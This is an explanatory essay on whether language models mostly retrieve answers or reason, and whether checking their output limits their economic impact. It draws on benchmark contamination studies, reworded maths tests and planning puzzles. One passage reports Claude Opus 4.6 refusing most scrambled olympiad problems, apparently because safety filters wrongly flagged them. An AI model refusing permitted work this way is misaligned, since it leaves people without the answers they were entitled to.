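# Do language models mainly retrieve, and does that limit how far they can transform the economy?

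## The claim, its terms and its steps

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models, and people use them to write, program, study and look things up. Researchers disagree about how language models produce their answers. Some think a language model mostly retrieves, meaning that it rebuilds answers from patterns in the text it learned from and does little real reasoning. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, argued this in a 2023 column for Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine.

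People who hold this view often worry about reliability too. If a model answers from a blurred memory, some of its answers will be wrong, and nobody can tell in advance which ones. A careful user may then spend so long checking them that the model saves hardly any time. A technology with that flaw would be unlikely to change the economy as deeply as steam power did.

### How a language model works

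Companies build a language model in stages, starting with pre-training. Software cuts an enormous body of text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The network takes in a stretch of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. After "The capital of France is", a good network gives "Paris" a high probability. The software then adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, to make the token that actually followed a little more likely next time. After trillions of tokens, the weights hold a great deal of information about grammar, facts and common ways of solving problems, but not as a list that anyone could read. To generate text, the program picks a likely token, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

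Further training on instructions and on people's preferences turns this text-completer into an assistant. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer stage, which matters more for the dispute. The model receives a problem, writes a long stretch of intermediate text and ends with an answer. A separate program, the verifier, tests the answer. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the weights to make sequences that end in correct answers more likely and others less likely. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model this way. The verifier typically checks only the final answer, so the procedure doesn't guarantee that the intermediate text is sound.

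That intermediate text is called the chain of thought. Quanta Magazine's July 2026 essay *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* traces it to a 2022 prompting trick, in which users got better answers to simple logic and maths problems by supplying worked examples or just asking the model to think step by step. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was the first of the reasoning models, which are trained to produce such text without being asked.

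A model's chain of thought may not be a record of its thinking, even though it reads like one. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2025) trained some models from scratch on formal problems together with a solver program's working, and others on the same kind of problems with unrelated working. The models trained on unrelated working did about as well, and did better on problems unlike those in training. The experiment shows that intermediate text can help a model without meaning anything, but it cannot settle what happens inside a commercial chatbot, because it used purpose-built models on formal tasks. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) takes the opposite side, and points out that training on next-word prediction alone never explicitly taught models to reason, whereas newer training aims to.

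A language model can also use tools. It writes a request in a fixed format, and ordinary software carries it out, for example by running a program, querying a search engine or checking a proof. The software then adds the result to the text from which the model continues. Much of what people now credit to "the model" comes from the model and its tools together.

### Three meanings of "search"

People in this debate use the word "search" for three different things, and the critics' position makes little sense until one pulls them apart.

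Kambhampati (2024) wrote in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* that language models are good at "a form of universal approximate retrieval". Approximate retrieval is his term for what a model does when it answers from its weights. He contrasted this with a database, which returns exactly the record it stored. A language model reconstructs a likely continuation word by word, mixing and matching as it goes, so it cannot guarantee that it will reproduce a complete answer from its training data. This process allows it to write something new, but also to make things up. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, gave a similar description in late 2023. In remarks that Willison (2023) posted on his weblog, Howard called the models "extremely flexible, fuzzy, compressed search engines". He meant this partly as praise, because he thought the operation becomes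 amazingly powerful when enough data is compressed into the weights.

A chess program searches over candidates. It generates possible solutions, tests them and keeps one that works. In Shaastra's interview *The future of AI is not LLMs* (2024), Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, called this kind of search an essential characteristic of reasoning, and gave the example of finding the shortest route between two cities on a map. Such a search needs a way to tell whether a candidate solves the problem. It also takes longer on harder problems, while a network uses the same amount of computation for each token, whatever the question.

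In everyday use, "search" means web search, or finding existing documents on the internet. Both people and models with a search tool can do this. *Deep Research Bench* (Bosse, Evans and colleagues, 2025) describes chat with web search as one of the most common uses of modern AI. Howard's "search engine" is a metaphor for the model's weights, so a model with no internet connection would still fit his description.

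The critics usually say that language models do approximate retrieval and don't search over candidate solutions. Kambhampati made both claims in one paragraph, writing that nothing in the models' training or use suggests principled reasoning, which often involves computationally hard search. Howard said that models lacked planning and failed at problems requiring trial and backtracking unless their training had included something similar. LeCun told the Big Technology Podcast in March 2025 that language models retrieve well but have no mechanism for searching a space of solutions, so engineers have to add one from outside.

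The denial was easier to defend in 2023 than it is now. François Chollet, who devised the ARC visual puzzles to test adaptation to novelty, had compared a language model to a database of small programs and the prompt to a query, in a passage that Willison also quoted. Then OpenAI's o3 did far better on those puzzles than its predecessors. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), Chollet suggested that o3 searches over possible chains of thought, guided by some model that evaluates them. He labelled this speculation, and OpenAI had not published the details. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) also treats extra computation while answering as a search problem.

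*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) stresses that "extra computation" covers different procedures. A system may write one long chain of thought, write many answers and take the most common, or pass each answer to a verifier until one succeeds. Only the last is plainly a search over candidates in the chess program's sense. Much of the dispute is about whether a single long chain, in which the model tries one approach, drops it and tries another, is also this kind of search.

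Kambhampati's position has shifted somewhat. *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, published by his group in October 2024 (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024), described earlier models as roughly "approximate retrievers" and said that o1 seemed to have the training of an "approximate reasoner". By July 2026 he was again telling Quanta Magazine that reasoning models, like their predecessors, perform approximate retrieval. He offered this as a working hypothesis and placed what the models do between pattern matching and reasoning, but closer to pattern matching. He compared the chain of thought to muttering to jog one's memory, where the words matter little as long as they bring up something useful. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told the magazine that the company's model reasons as a human would, and that some of the older critical results reflected a quirk of models now obsolete. Neither man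 disputes that the models can produce correct results on hard problems.

### The argument in five steps

Written out in full, the argument runs as follows.

1. Language models owe most of their performance to approximate retrieval.
2. Approximate retrieval fails on unfamiliar cases, and users cannot predict where.
3. People therefore have to check what the models produce.
4. Checking takes up much of the time that the models save.
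5. The technology therefore falls short of transformative AI.

This argument combines claims from several people, and it would be unfair to attribute all of it to any one of them. The first steps come from Kambhampati, Howard and LeCun, and the middle steps come from people who write about using the tools at work. Some of LeCun's statements are in tension with the conclusion. He told Shaastra that transforming the world doesn't require human-level AI, and in the French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* he calls language models superhuman at translation and some coding, while denying that they lead to human-level intelligence.

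The claim about mechanism can be true without the claim about usefulness, and vice versa. A system that reasons may still need checking. Valmeekam and colleagues credited o1 with something like reasoning but criticized it in the same paper for giving no guarantees about its output. They therefore put it in a loop with an external verifier. People's reasoning needs checking too, so firms pay auditors to review their accountants' work.

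A system that only retrieves may be very useful where answers are easy to check. Kambhampati has long recommended an arrangement he calls LLM-Modulo, in which a language model proposes a solution, a sound verifier tests it, and any errors it finds go back to the model in the prompt for the next attempt. If the verifier is a program, people spend almost no time checking whatever the program can certify, and a bad guess wastes only computer time. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute gave Quanta Magazine the example of AlphaFold, Google's tool for predicting protein structures, which biologists use even though it works by statistical associations that nobody understands.

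How a model produces its answers still affects its usefulness in one way, through trust. Mitchell worries that a model may be right for the wrong reasons. A user who knew that a system followed a reliable procedure could safely check less of its output. This matters most for work that no program can verify.

### What would count for or against each step

One sign that a model mostly retrieves its answers would be a sharp drop in its scores when a tester changes the surface of a problem but not its logic. Kambhampati's group made this kind of change by renaming the objects and actions in planning problems. The drop is weak evidence unless the altered problem is no harder for someone who reasons through it. Kambhampati compares the problem of telling reasoning from retrieval to an interview question, why manhole covers are round. The first candidate to hear it had to think, but a good answer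 now mostly shows that the candidate has studied the question bank. Evidence against this step would include correct solutions to problems with no close match in the training text, and signs of a general procedure at work inside the network.

*Molecular Déjà Vu* (September 2026) reports that frontier models reproduce stored values of molecular properties digit by digit. On one dataset, QM7, only a few models did this, and only at high reasoning settings. More chain of thought can therefore improve recall, so a gain from longer "thinking" is not by itself evidence of reasoning. However, Claude Opus 5 retrieved more than half the values on two other datasets while writing far less intermediate text than the other models, and the mechanism remains unknown. The finding concerns recalled numbers and is little evidence of how a model handles a problem whose answer nobody has written down.

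Much also depends on how broadly "retrieval" is defined. If it means rebuilding answers that already exist in the training text, the claim is testable, and failure on unfamiliar problems follows naturally. If it also covers recombining familiar steps into a solution nobody had written before, almost any success fits the claim, and step 2 no longer follows, since a system that can recombine steps may handle many unfamiliar problems. *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*, a 2024 post, defines general reasoning as careful step-by-step thinking together with the ability to apply it in novel situations. The post also notes a theoretical result that the underlying architecture can support general reasoning when it uses a chain of thought. Whether training produces such reasoning is a separate question, and a later edit to the post counts o1-preview's results as significant evidence that it can.

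Step 2 holds only if errors are both frequent on unfamiliar cases and hard to foresee. Alex Kantrowitz, who hosts the Big Technology Podcast, described the worry to LeCun as a hundred-page report that is five per cent wrong, with no way to know which five per cent. The step would be weaker if errors clustered in recognisable places or if models reliably flagged their own doubtful answers. The argument must also rule out a rival explanation, which the 2024 post attributes to the AI researchers Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken. If a model gets each step of a task right 95 per cent of the time, independently, it completes fifteen steps with probability 0.95¹⁵, or about 46 per cent. At 99 per cent per step, the figure is 86 per cent. Failure on long problems may therefore reflect ordinary unreliability, which better training can reduce, rather than an inability to reason.

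The least contested step is that users have to check the answers, at least as a description of the products. In *What Would A Serious AI Product Look Like?*, Glyph notes that the small print under Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT tells people to check the answers, and asks how anyone is supposed to know which information is important enough to check. The step would fail for a given task if the model's error rate fell below the rate people already accept in work they do not review, or if a program could do the checking.

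Whether checking cancels the gain depends on the task. The net time saved is the time a task takes by hand minus all the human time it takes with a model, including review and repair. A completed sudoku takes much less time to check than to solve, but the reverse can be true of a table of statistics. In *The Deep Research problem*, the analyst Benedict Evans tried to trace smartphone market shares that OpenAI's research tool had given him. One cited source did not show the figure. The other led back to a survey firm whose numbers, 63 per cent Android and 36 per cent iPhone, were roughly the opposite of the tool's. He concluded that the tool saves no time if every number has to be checked, because checking a number means finding it again. Trials that time whole tasks, including review, can support or undermine this step in a way that examples cannot, and a break-even calculation can show how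 much checking a given task allows before the model stops saving time.

The last step depends on how much change counts as transforming the economy. The term "transformative AI" comes from *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Holden Karnofsky's rough definition covers any AI that sets off a change in civilisation at least as great as the agricultural or industrial revolution. The organisation, now called Coefficient Giving, later stressed in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* that it meant an extremely large change, which may differ from the usual meaning of a transformative technology. A tool that saved office workers several hours a week could still fall far short of this definition.

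Karnofsky added a more detailed definition, which an AI system can meet in any of three ways. It can do all the work that human scientists would need to do to develop a technology that drives such a transition. It can perform, at roughly the cost of human labour, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs or more than half of world wages. Or it can itself be the main driver of the transition, as a surveillance or weapons technology might be. The first two require the system to do the work "unaided", so a model whose every output needs a human check meets neither, however broad its knowledge.

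The rough definition has no such condition. An AI that sped up a few sciences enormously, while people checked its work throughout, could still bring about a transition on that scale, and Karnofsky explicitly allowed for systems that lack many human abilities. Small net savings on tasks that make up a small share of wages would support step 5, and growth estimates built from such savings are one way to test it. A measured acceleration of research or output well beyond what earlier technologies produced would count against it, as would people accepting AI work without review on the scale of whole occupations.

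## Exam questions: leaked, reworded and new tests

Examiners use a small number of questions to judge how well someone knows the whole syllabus. This usually works with people because they can't memorise every question that might come up. A law student who answers fifty questions correctly has probably learned a good deal of law. A language model, however, may have read those fifty questions and their answers during training. Researchers call this contamination, and it is the simplest way for a model to do well on an exam by retrieval alone.

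### How a leak inflates a score

Suppose that a share c of the questions leaked into the training text and that the model answers all of these correctly. Suppose also that it would get a share r of the questions right if it had never seen any of them. The observed score is then

c + (1 − c)r

If a fifth of the questions leaked and the model's true rate is 60 per cent, it scores 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.68, eight points too high. In general, a leak adds c(1 − r), where c is the share of questions that leaked and r is the true rate, so it adds much less to a strong model's score than to a weak one's. With the same leak, a model with a true rate of 95 per cent scores only 96. A strong model's score on an easy exam is therefore little evidence of whether the questions leaked. The formula gives roughly a worst case, because it assumes the model gets every leaked question right, and a model can read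 a question in training without retaining the answer.

The direct way to find a leak is to search the training text. Developers commonly remove documents that share long runs of words with a test, though this can miss paraphrases. Most companies keep their training text private, so outsiders need indirect methods. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) measured the probability each model assigned to the test's text. The researchers added up the logarithms of the probabilities of a question's tokens and divided by the number of characters. A model tends to give higher values to text that it saw in training.

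Another method is to change a question and check whether models still give the old answer. In *GSM-SEM*, Singh, Tu and colleagues (2026) found rewritten maths problems whose numbers had changed by mistake, making the original answer wrong. Models sometimes gave the original answer anyway, which is hard to explain unless they had memorised it.

### New questions of the same kind

The cleanest check is a new exam of equal difficulty. Much of this work starts from GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 school maths problems that OpenAI published in 2021 and that require only basic arithmetic. Zhang and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, had people write a private counterpart, GSM1k, without using language models.

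The writers produced 2,108 problems. Other people then solved each one without seeing the intended answer, and the team threw out every problem where their answer differed from the intended one. After a quality audit and a final cut to make the answers similar in size to those in GSM8K, 1,205 problems remained.

A lower score on GSM1k means little if its problems are harder than GSM8K's, so the team compared the two tests. They showed 19 people sets of five problems, four from GSM8K and one from GSM1k, and asked them to pick the odd one out. The participants were right 21.83 per cent of the time, against 20 per cent for guessing. Another 14 people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems in fifteen minutes and 4.36 GSM1k problems, so GSM1k may even be slightly easier. Two early models whose training data predated GSM8K also scored about the same on both tests.

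The team ran its tests between April and July 2024. The worst-affected models scored about eight points lower on the new problems. Microsoft's Phi models and those of the French company Mistral scored lower at almost every size, while the leading GPT, Claude and Gemini models dropped little or not at all. Models that assigned more probability to the old test also tended to have larger gaps, with a rank correlation of 0.36. This suggests that memory explains only part of the gap. One group of models had a few GSM8K problems in its published training data and showed hardly any gap. Zhang and colleagues point out that developers can also overfit to a test that hasn't leaked, by training on similar problems or by releasing whichever version of a model scores best.

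Even the inflated scores mostly reflected real ability. Phi-2 scored six points lower on the new problems but still solved more than half of them, and it cannot have seen them before. The frontier models showed no such gap, either because their training data had been carefully cleaned or because they were able enough that leaks made no difference. Zhang and colleagues leaned towards the second explanation, because Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family without a gap, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone. By the formula above, leaks can barely raise the score of a model that can already solve 95 per cent of such problems. GSM1k therefore shows that the frontier models of 2024 could solve new school-level problems, but not whether they had also seen the old ones.

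### Changed names, numbers and clauses

Critics can still argue that a model solves new problems of a familiar type by recognising the type, recalling the usual steps and filling in the new numbers. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, most of them at Apple, tested this possibility in *GSM-Symbolic* (2024). They turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates with slots for names and numbers, generated 50 versions of each, and tested 25 models on the resulting 5,000 questions.

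They also made harder questions by adding one or two clauses that change the calculation. In one example, the price of a phone call falls after ten minutes. The harder version adds a second price cut after 25 minutes and a discount on large bills. A separate set adds a clause that sounds relevant and changes nothing. These are some of their results, in per cent correct:

| Model | Original 100 questions | Names and numbers changed | Two real clauses added | Irrelevant clause added |
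|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95.0 | 91.7 | 72.4 | 54.1 |
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Llama3-8b-instruct | 74.0 | 74.6 | 28.3 | 18.6 |

The second column of scores deserves the least attention, though it got a lot. The differences from the original are small, and a score of 95 per cent on 100 questions has a standard error of about two points from chance alone. Mirzadeh and colleagues treated the original score as a fixed number and found most of the drops statistically significant. Other researchers replied that the original 100 questions are also a sample. Mirzadeh and colleagues concede in an appendix that the drops are not significant if the questions are treated that way.

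The harder questions separate the models more clearly. Llama3-8b-instruct's score fell from 74.6 per cent to 53.8 with one extra clause and 28.3 with two. If each clause simply added one more chance of an independent slip, the score should fall by a roughly constant factor, but the second clause reduced it by a larger proportion than the first. A clause can add more than one step, which may account for some of this. The score of o1-preview, a reasoning model, hardly changed, so the small model's limitation on longer problems wasn't common to all language models, even in 2024.

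The irrelevant clause lowered scores the most. In one question Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and a Llama model both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that the training data included many problems in which such a remark required subtraction, and that the models copied the step. They then put eight solved versions of the same question in the prompt, all without the irrelevant clause. This barely helped most of the stronger models, although a pupil who had just seen those solutions would presumably have realised that the clause didn't matter.

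This is the paper's best evidence for retrieval, since the added clause does not change the arithmetic needed and the losses are far larger than chance would explain. But people expect the information in a maths problem to matter, and some of the added clauses can be read in more than one way. One question asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate 3 loaves of sourdough and 2 muffins". The intended answer ignores the donation, but a reader might reasonably wonder why it was mentioned. Mirzadeh and colleagues say that a pupil who understood the maths would not vary as the models did, but they did not test pupils.

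Testers can also alter multiple-choice exams, including medical ones, by replacing the correct option with "none of the other answers". A model that only associates a question with the wording of its answer will no longer find that wording and may pick a tempting wrong option. But the change also makes the question harder for doctors, who must rule out every other option instead of recognising the right one. A drop in a model's score therefore can't count as evidence of memorisation until it is compared with how people do on the same altered questions.

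### The same tests on newer models

All the models in the table are from 2024 or earlier. Researchers have since repeated the tests on better models, and the large drops in scores from simple changes to the questions have mostly disappeared.

*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) applies seven kinds of change, at increasing strength, to the same 100 source questions. Irrelevant context still lowered scores, but they collapsed only for GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024 that had already done badly on the kiwi-style questions.

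Singh and colleagues, at Oracle, ran GSM-Symbolic on 14 model settings, the newest of which was GPT-5.1. Changing names and numbers lowered scores by an average of 2.4 points compared with the original GSM8K questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 0.9 points, and GPT-5 at its medium reasoning setting lost 1.3. The team then rewrote the stories while keeping the calculation and the answer, for example by turning a plague infecting a town into a rumour spreading through one. Rewriting the original questions this way lowered scores by 4.0 points. Both changes together lowered them by 8.3. Reasoning models did only marginally better than the others.

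Part of that loss comes from how the team picked its questions. They gave each rewritten question to three older models and discarded many of those that all three solved, which made the remaining set harder. When they discarded all of those questions, the average relative drop rose to about 28 per cent, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the filter. Two people reviewed every question for quality and coherence, but this is a weaker check on difficulty than timing people on both versions, as Zhang's group did.

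Some of the rewritten questions may also be faulty. In one original, Arjun takes $1,100 to a shop and spends all but $11. He buys four packets of crackers at 25 cents each and spends the rest on pretzels at a dollar each, which gets him 1,088 pretzels. In the rewritten version, Priya "spent $1100" and ended up with one per cent of her money as change. If she spent the full $1,100, as the wording literally says, the answer is 1,099. Singh and colleagues present this as a case where indirect wording makes a problem harder, but a model that read the question carefully could lose the mark.

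The team applied the same rewriting to three other tests. Scores fell by about five points on a test from 2022, negligibly on one from mid-2024, and not at all on one released in November 2025. Leaks would produce this pattern, because older tests have had longer to spread across the internet. But the three tests cover different skills, so their age may not explain the different results.

Results on harder exams are similar. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) took problems from the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school pupils, and scrambled the text in 13 ways. For example, they reversed words, alternated letters from two problems, or wrote the text back and forth across a grid. In nearly every case the prompt explained how to undo the change. GPT-5.4's score fell by three per cent on average and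 Gemini 3.1 Pro's by eight per cent. Models with published weights did much worse, with average losses of up to 54 per cent.

Much of this loss probably comes from difficulty reading the text rather than from weak reasoning. Tokens usually cover several letters, so text broken into single letters reaches a model in an unfamiliar form. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 99 per cent of the 2024 problems when the text ran back and forth in horizontal rows, but only 65 per cent of the same problems when it ran up and down in columns. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52 per cent, but Golikov and colleagues attribute this to refusals and suspect that safety filters wrongly flagged the scrambled text as an attempt to trick the model.

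The small losses don't prove that the models reason either, because the test leaves the numbers and answers unchanged, and the problems were public before these models came out. A model could unscramble a problem, recognise it and recall the answer. The test rules out only retrieval that depends on the exact wording.

*Answer-Centric or Reasoning-Driven?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a result less favourable to the models. It tested ten reasoning models on 158 simple Chinese questions with small edits meant to make the familiar answer wrong. The models averaged 28 per cent, with OpenAI's o3 at 26 and DeepSeek-R1 at 23. One edited puzzle was about the number of corners of a square, and models answered five when the correct answer was four. They may have been recalling a well-known riddle about cutting one corner off a square, where the answer is five.

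Wu and colleagues then put the correct answer in the prompt, which raised the average score to 85 per cent. Hiding the answer in an otherwise complete solution lowered the score again. They concluded that the models' memory is anchored to answers. But anyone does better when given the answer, and the experiment changed the prompt, not what the models had memorised. A more informative result is that models given the correct answer still rejected it about 15 per cent of the time. Either they kept reverting to the familiar version of the question or some of the questions were unclear. The low scores are evidence that reasoning models from early 2025 would be misled by a question resembling one they knew, but they can't show whether the models of late 2026 still would be.

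The second result comes from *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026), a competition to find out how models solve olympiad-style problems. In its examples, frontier models lost accuracy when the organisers renamed variables, inserted distractions or made similar changes. The examples show that frontier models still fail in this way, but not how often.

### What a drop can show

A drop in a model's score after rewording has at least four possible causes: the model memorised the original, the new version is harder or badly written, the model has trouble reading it, or the difference is due to chance. The case for memorisation is strong only when the tester has ruled out the other three. GSM1k comes closest to doing this, because the team timed people on both exams. The team found modest score inflation in some models and little in the best. Adding irrelevant clauses to questions in GSM-Symbolic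 produced much larger drops, too large to be chance, but the study had no human comparison.

Even when a model scores lower on new questions because it had memorized answers to the old ones, it may still have the skill being tested. Phi-2, for example, had probably memorized some answers and also learned some arithmetic. The five-step argument holds only if models owe *most* of their performance to recall, and in that case scores should collapse on new questions instead of dropping by a few points.

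A small drop in score shows that a model doesn't depend on the exact names, numbers or phrasing, but the model may still have recalled the method. Every version of a GSM-Symbolic template needs the same steps in the same order, so a model that retrieved those steps and did the sums would score equally well on all of them. This counts as retrieval on the broad definition. It is also how a good pupil solves a familiar type of problem, and the answer would still be useful to someone with such a problem. The two views lead to different predictions only for problems that need a new combination of steps, and a school maths test contains hardly any of these.

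Exams written after a model's training ended are better for this purpose, particularly when they call for original proofs. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced a gold-medal score on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, whose six problems were new. The olympiad's own coordinators graded Google's solutions. OpenAI had former medallists grade its model's work, so its result was a company claim, although the proofs were public. Leaked questions can't explain either result. Critics can still object that olympiad problems draw on known techniques and that the models had read thousands of past solutions. But the human contestants had prepared in roughly the same way, and most of them didn't win gold.

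### Why a good score may not carry over to work

Even if no questions ever leaked, an exam score could be a poor guide to how useful a model is in an office, because exams were designed for people, whose abilities tend to go together. A person who passes a law exam can usually also read a client's letter, notice that a document is missing and remember what the client said yesterday, so examiners don't test those abilities. They can't take them for granted in a language model, and few test designers have checked whether a model's score on their questions predicts its performance in any job.

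Comparisons with human candidates can also mislead, because a percentile depends on who else sat the exam. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had scored in around the top tenth on a simulated American bar exam. Eric Martínez later estimated a lower percentile for the same answers, partly because the original comparison group included many people retaking the exam after failing it. His estimate no longer placed GPT-4 among the best candidates.

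Competition between companies also makes scores less reliable, because once a test becomes well known, developers train on similar material and choose between versions of a model by their scores on it. Practising for an IQ test similarly raises people's scores without making them much better at anything else. The tests may also contain mistakes. In February 2026 OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of real programming problems, and found that frontier models had seen some of the problems in training and that many of the automatic tests were faulty. Leaked problems raise a model's score and tests that reject correct programs lower it, so the published score could be too high or too low.

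Exam questions also contain the facts needed and usually little else, and each has one right answer. A request at work may come at the bottom of a long email thread, most of it irrelevant. Mirzadeh's questions with irrelevant clauses are closer to this than the original questions were, so it matters a good deal for usefulness that newer models mostly cope with them, whether or not they do so by reasoning. Golikov and colleagues found a similar weakness, which an exam that presents each question separately would miss, by putting several unrelated maths problems in one prompt and marking only the last. Every model with published weights that they tested, from 7 to 120 billion parameters, did worse as the number of earlier problems grew, while the leading commercial models held up better.

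Refusals are another example. Claude Opus 4.6 failed on the scrambled problems mostly because it declined to answer, so we can infer almost nothing about its mathematical ability from those failures. A refusal is still a failure for someone who needs the problem solved, but they can see it immediately. A confident wrong answer is worse for the user because it takes time to spot. An examiner with the answer key can mark a thousand responses in seconds, so the score doesn't include the time someone without the key would need to find the wrong ones.

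## Planning problems and puzzles in altered form

Planning problems allow a stricter test than reworded school maths. A tester can replace every meaningful word in a problem without changing its logic, make the problem as large as they like, and use a program to check the answers.

### Blocks World with its words replaced

Blocks World is one of the oldest planning problems in AI. Blocks stand on a table, singly or in stacks, and a hand moves one block at a time. The hand can pick up a block from the table, put one down, lift one off another block, or stack one on another. A block must have nothing on top of it before the hand can move it or stack another block on it. Each problem gives a starting arrangement and a goal, and the solution is a list of moves.

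In one Blocks World problem, a red block stands on a blue one, a yellow block stands on an orange one, and the goal is to have orange on red. Four moves are enough: lifting yellow off orange, putting it on the table, picking up orange and stacking it on red. GPT-4's plan was valid but took six moves, because it also moved the red block to the table unnecessarily. A valid plan is easy to find for any Blocks World problem by putting every block on the table and then building the goal stacks from the bottom up. Searching over candidate plans is only necessary to find the shortest one.

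Kambhampati's group turned this problem into a test of retrieval. In *PlanBench*, Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues (2022) generated 600 problems and disguised each one by changing its wording. "Pick up" became "attack", "put down" became "succumb", and one object "craves" another instead of being on it. The prompt described when each action was possible and what it changed, so it contained everything needed to solve the problem. Another version replaced these words with random strings of letters and digits.

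A conventional planner uses a formal list of actions, the conditions each one requires and the facts it changes. It tries sequences of actions until one reaches the goal. Consistent renaming does not affect its search, because it treats names only as labels. A system that relies on remembered text about stacking blocks should do much worse on the renamed version, because hardly any text describes objects that crave each other. People would probably find that version harder too, so a modest drop in score would be weak evidence of retrieval.

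The early drops were large. GPT-4 solved 34.3 per cent of the ordinary problems, but only 4.3 per cent of those with misleading words and 2 per cent of those with random strings. In a later test, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati told GPT-4 how to translate the misleading words back into ordinary ones, and it still solved only 10 per cent (*LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, 2024). A solver that could combine this simple translation with what it knew about blocks should have recovered most of the loss. These results were good evidence for the retrieval account of GPT-4, although it also failed on most of the ordinary problems.

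In the same paper, OpenAI's o1-preview was the first model to break this pattern. It solved 97.8 per cent of the ordinary problems, 52.8 per cent of those with misleading words and 37.3 per cent of those with newly generated random strings. No earlier model had reached 5 per cent on the misleading version. Valmeekam and colleagues found a similar drop, from 94 per cent to 52, on a problem about delivering packages by truck and plane. The original wording still helped o1-preview a great deal, but it can't have solved the random-string problems by recalling their text, because the strings had never been published.

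o1-preview also had trouble with larger problems, solving 23.6 per cent of 110 ordinary problems that needed at least 20 moves. When the researchers gave it 100 problems with impossible goals, it identified 27 as impossible but wrote full plans for 54, all necessarily wrong. Anyone using it to find out whether a goal could be reached would therefore have had to check every plan. Fast Downward, a free conventional planner, solved all 600 standard problems on a personal computer in about a quarter of a second each. o1-preview took 40 seconds on average and cost about 42 dollars per hundred problems.

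### The 2025 and 2026 models

In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) gave models a much harder test. They generated 45 new tasks in each of eight domains from an international planning competition, including Blocks World problems with up to 477 blocks. The models got one attempt at each task and no tools, and a program checked every plan. For comparison, the team ran conventional planners for up to 30 minutes per task, including LAMA, a common baseline, and Scorpion Maidu, which had won a track of the 2023 competition. A revised version of the paper added newer Gemini models. The table gives the number of tasks solved out of 360.

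| System | Ordinary names | Random strings |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planner) | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (planner) | 204 | 204 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead of 11 tasks over the best planner means little because there was only one attempt per task. The drop in score from the first column to the second is more informative. GPT-4.1 lost its entire score, DeepSeek R1 lost 41 per cent, GPT-5 lost 26 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 6 per cent. If the models worked mainly by matching familiar words, Gemini 3.1 Pro could not have kept 94 per cent of its score once those words were removed.

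A model might still recognise a disguised problem and recall a standard method for solving it. Corrêa and colleagues read Gemini 3.1 Pro's chains of thought and found that it regularly recognised four of the eight domains, including Blocks World, from their structure alone. It never identified the other four, yet it lost only seven tasks there. By the study's figures, it also lost seven, from a smaller total, in the domains it recognised. Recognition therefore doesn't seem to explain why its score held up.

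The models' results varied widely between domains. They did best where the same short routine works repeatedly, such as collecting spanners and tightening nuts. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 45 of those tasks, and LAMA solved 15. In a domain where several planetary rovers divide the work of taking samples and pictures, Gemini solved 16 and LAMA 34. Gemini also did worse than all three planners in Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle where a careless push can leave a box permanently stuck. In Blocks World, its chains of thought often followed the simple textbook recipe of unstacking everything and rebuilding, which counts as retrieving a method on the broad definition. But a model can't look up every step for a new arrangement, so it has to keep accurate track of the blocks over hundreds of moves to carry out the recipe correctly.

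### Where a simple routine isn't enough

The 8-puzzle has eight numbered tiles and one gap in a three-by-three frame, and the player slides tiles into the gap until the numbers are in order. Moving one tile into place often disturbs another, so the player has to look ahead. Schepanowski and Ling (2025), in *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models*, gave four models 50 random puzzles without letting them run code. GPT-5-Thinking did best, solving 30 per cent when the prompt included three worked examples of a simple search. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved at most one puzzle on its first attempts, and most of its failures were illegal moves.

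GPT-5-Thinking improved to 68 per cent when the researchers gave it up to three more attempts. Each new attempt started from the last legal position, and the prompt included the length of the shortest solution and an explanation of the previous error. The puzzles it solved this way took an average of 24 minutes and 75,000 tokens.

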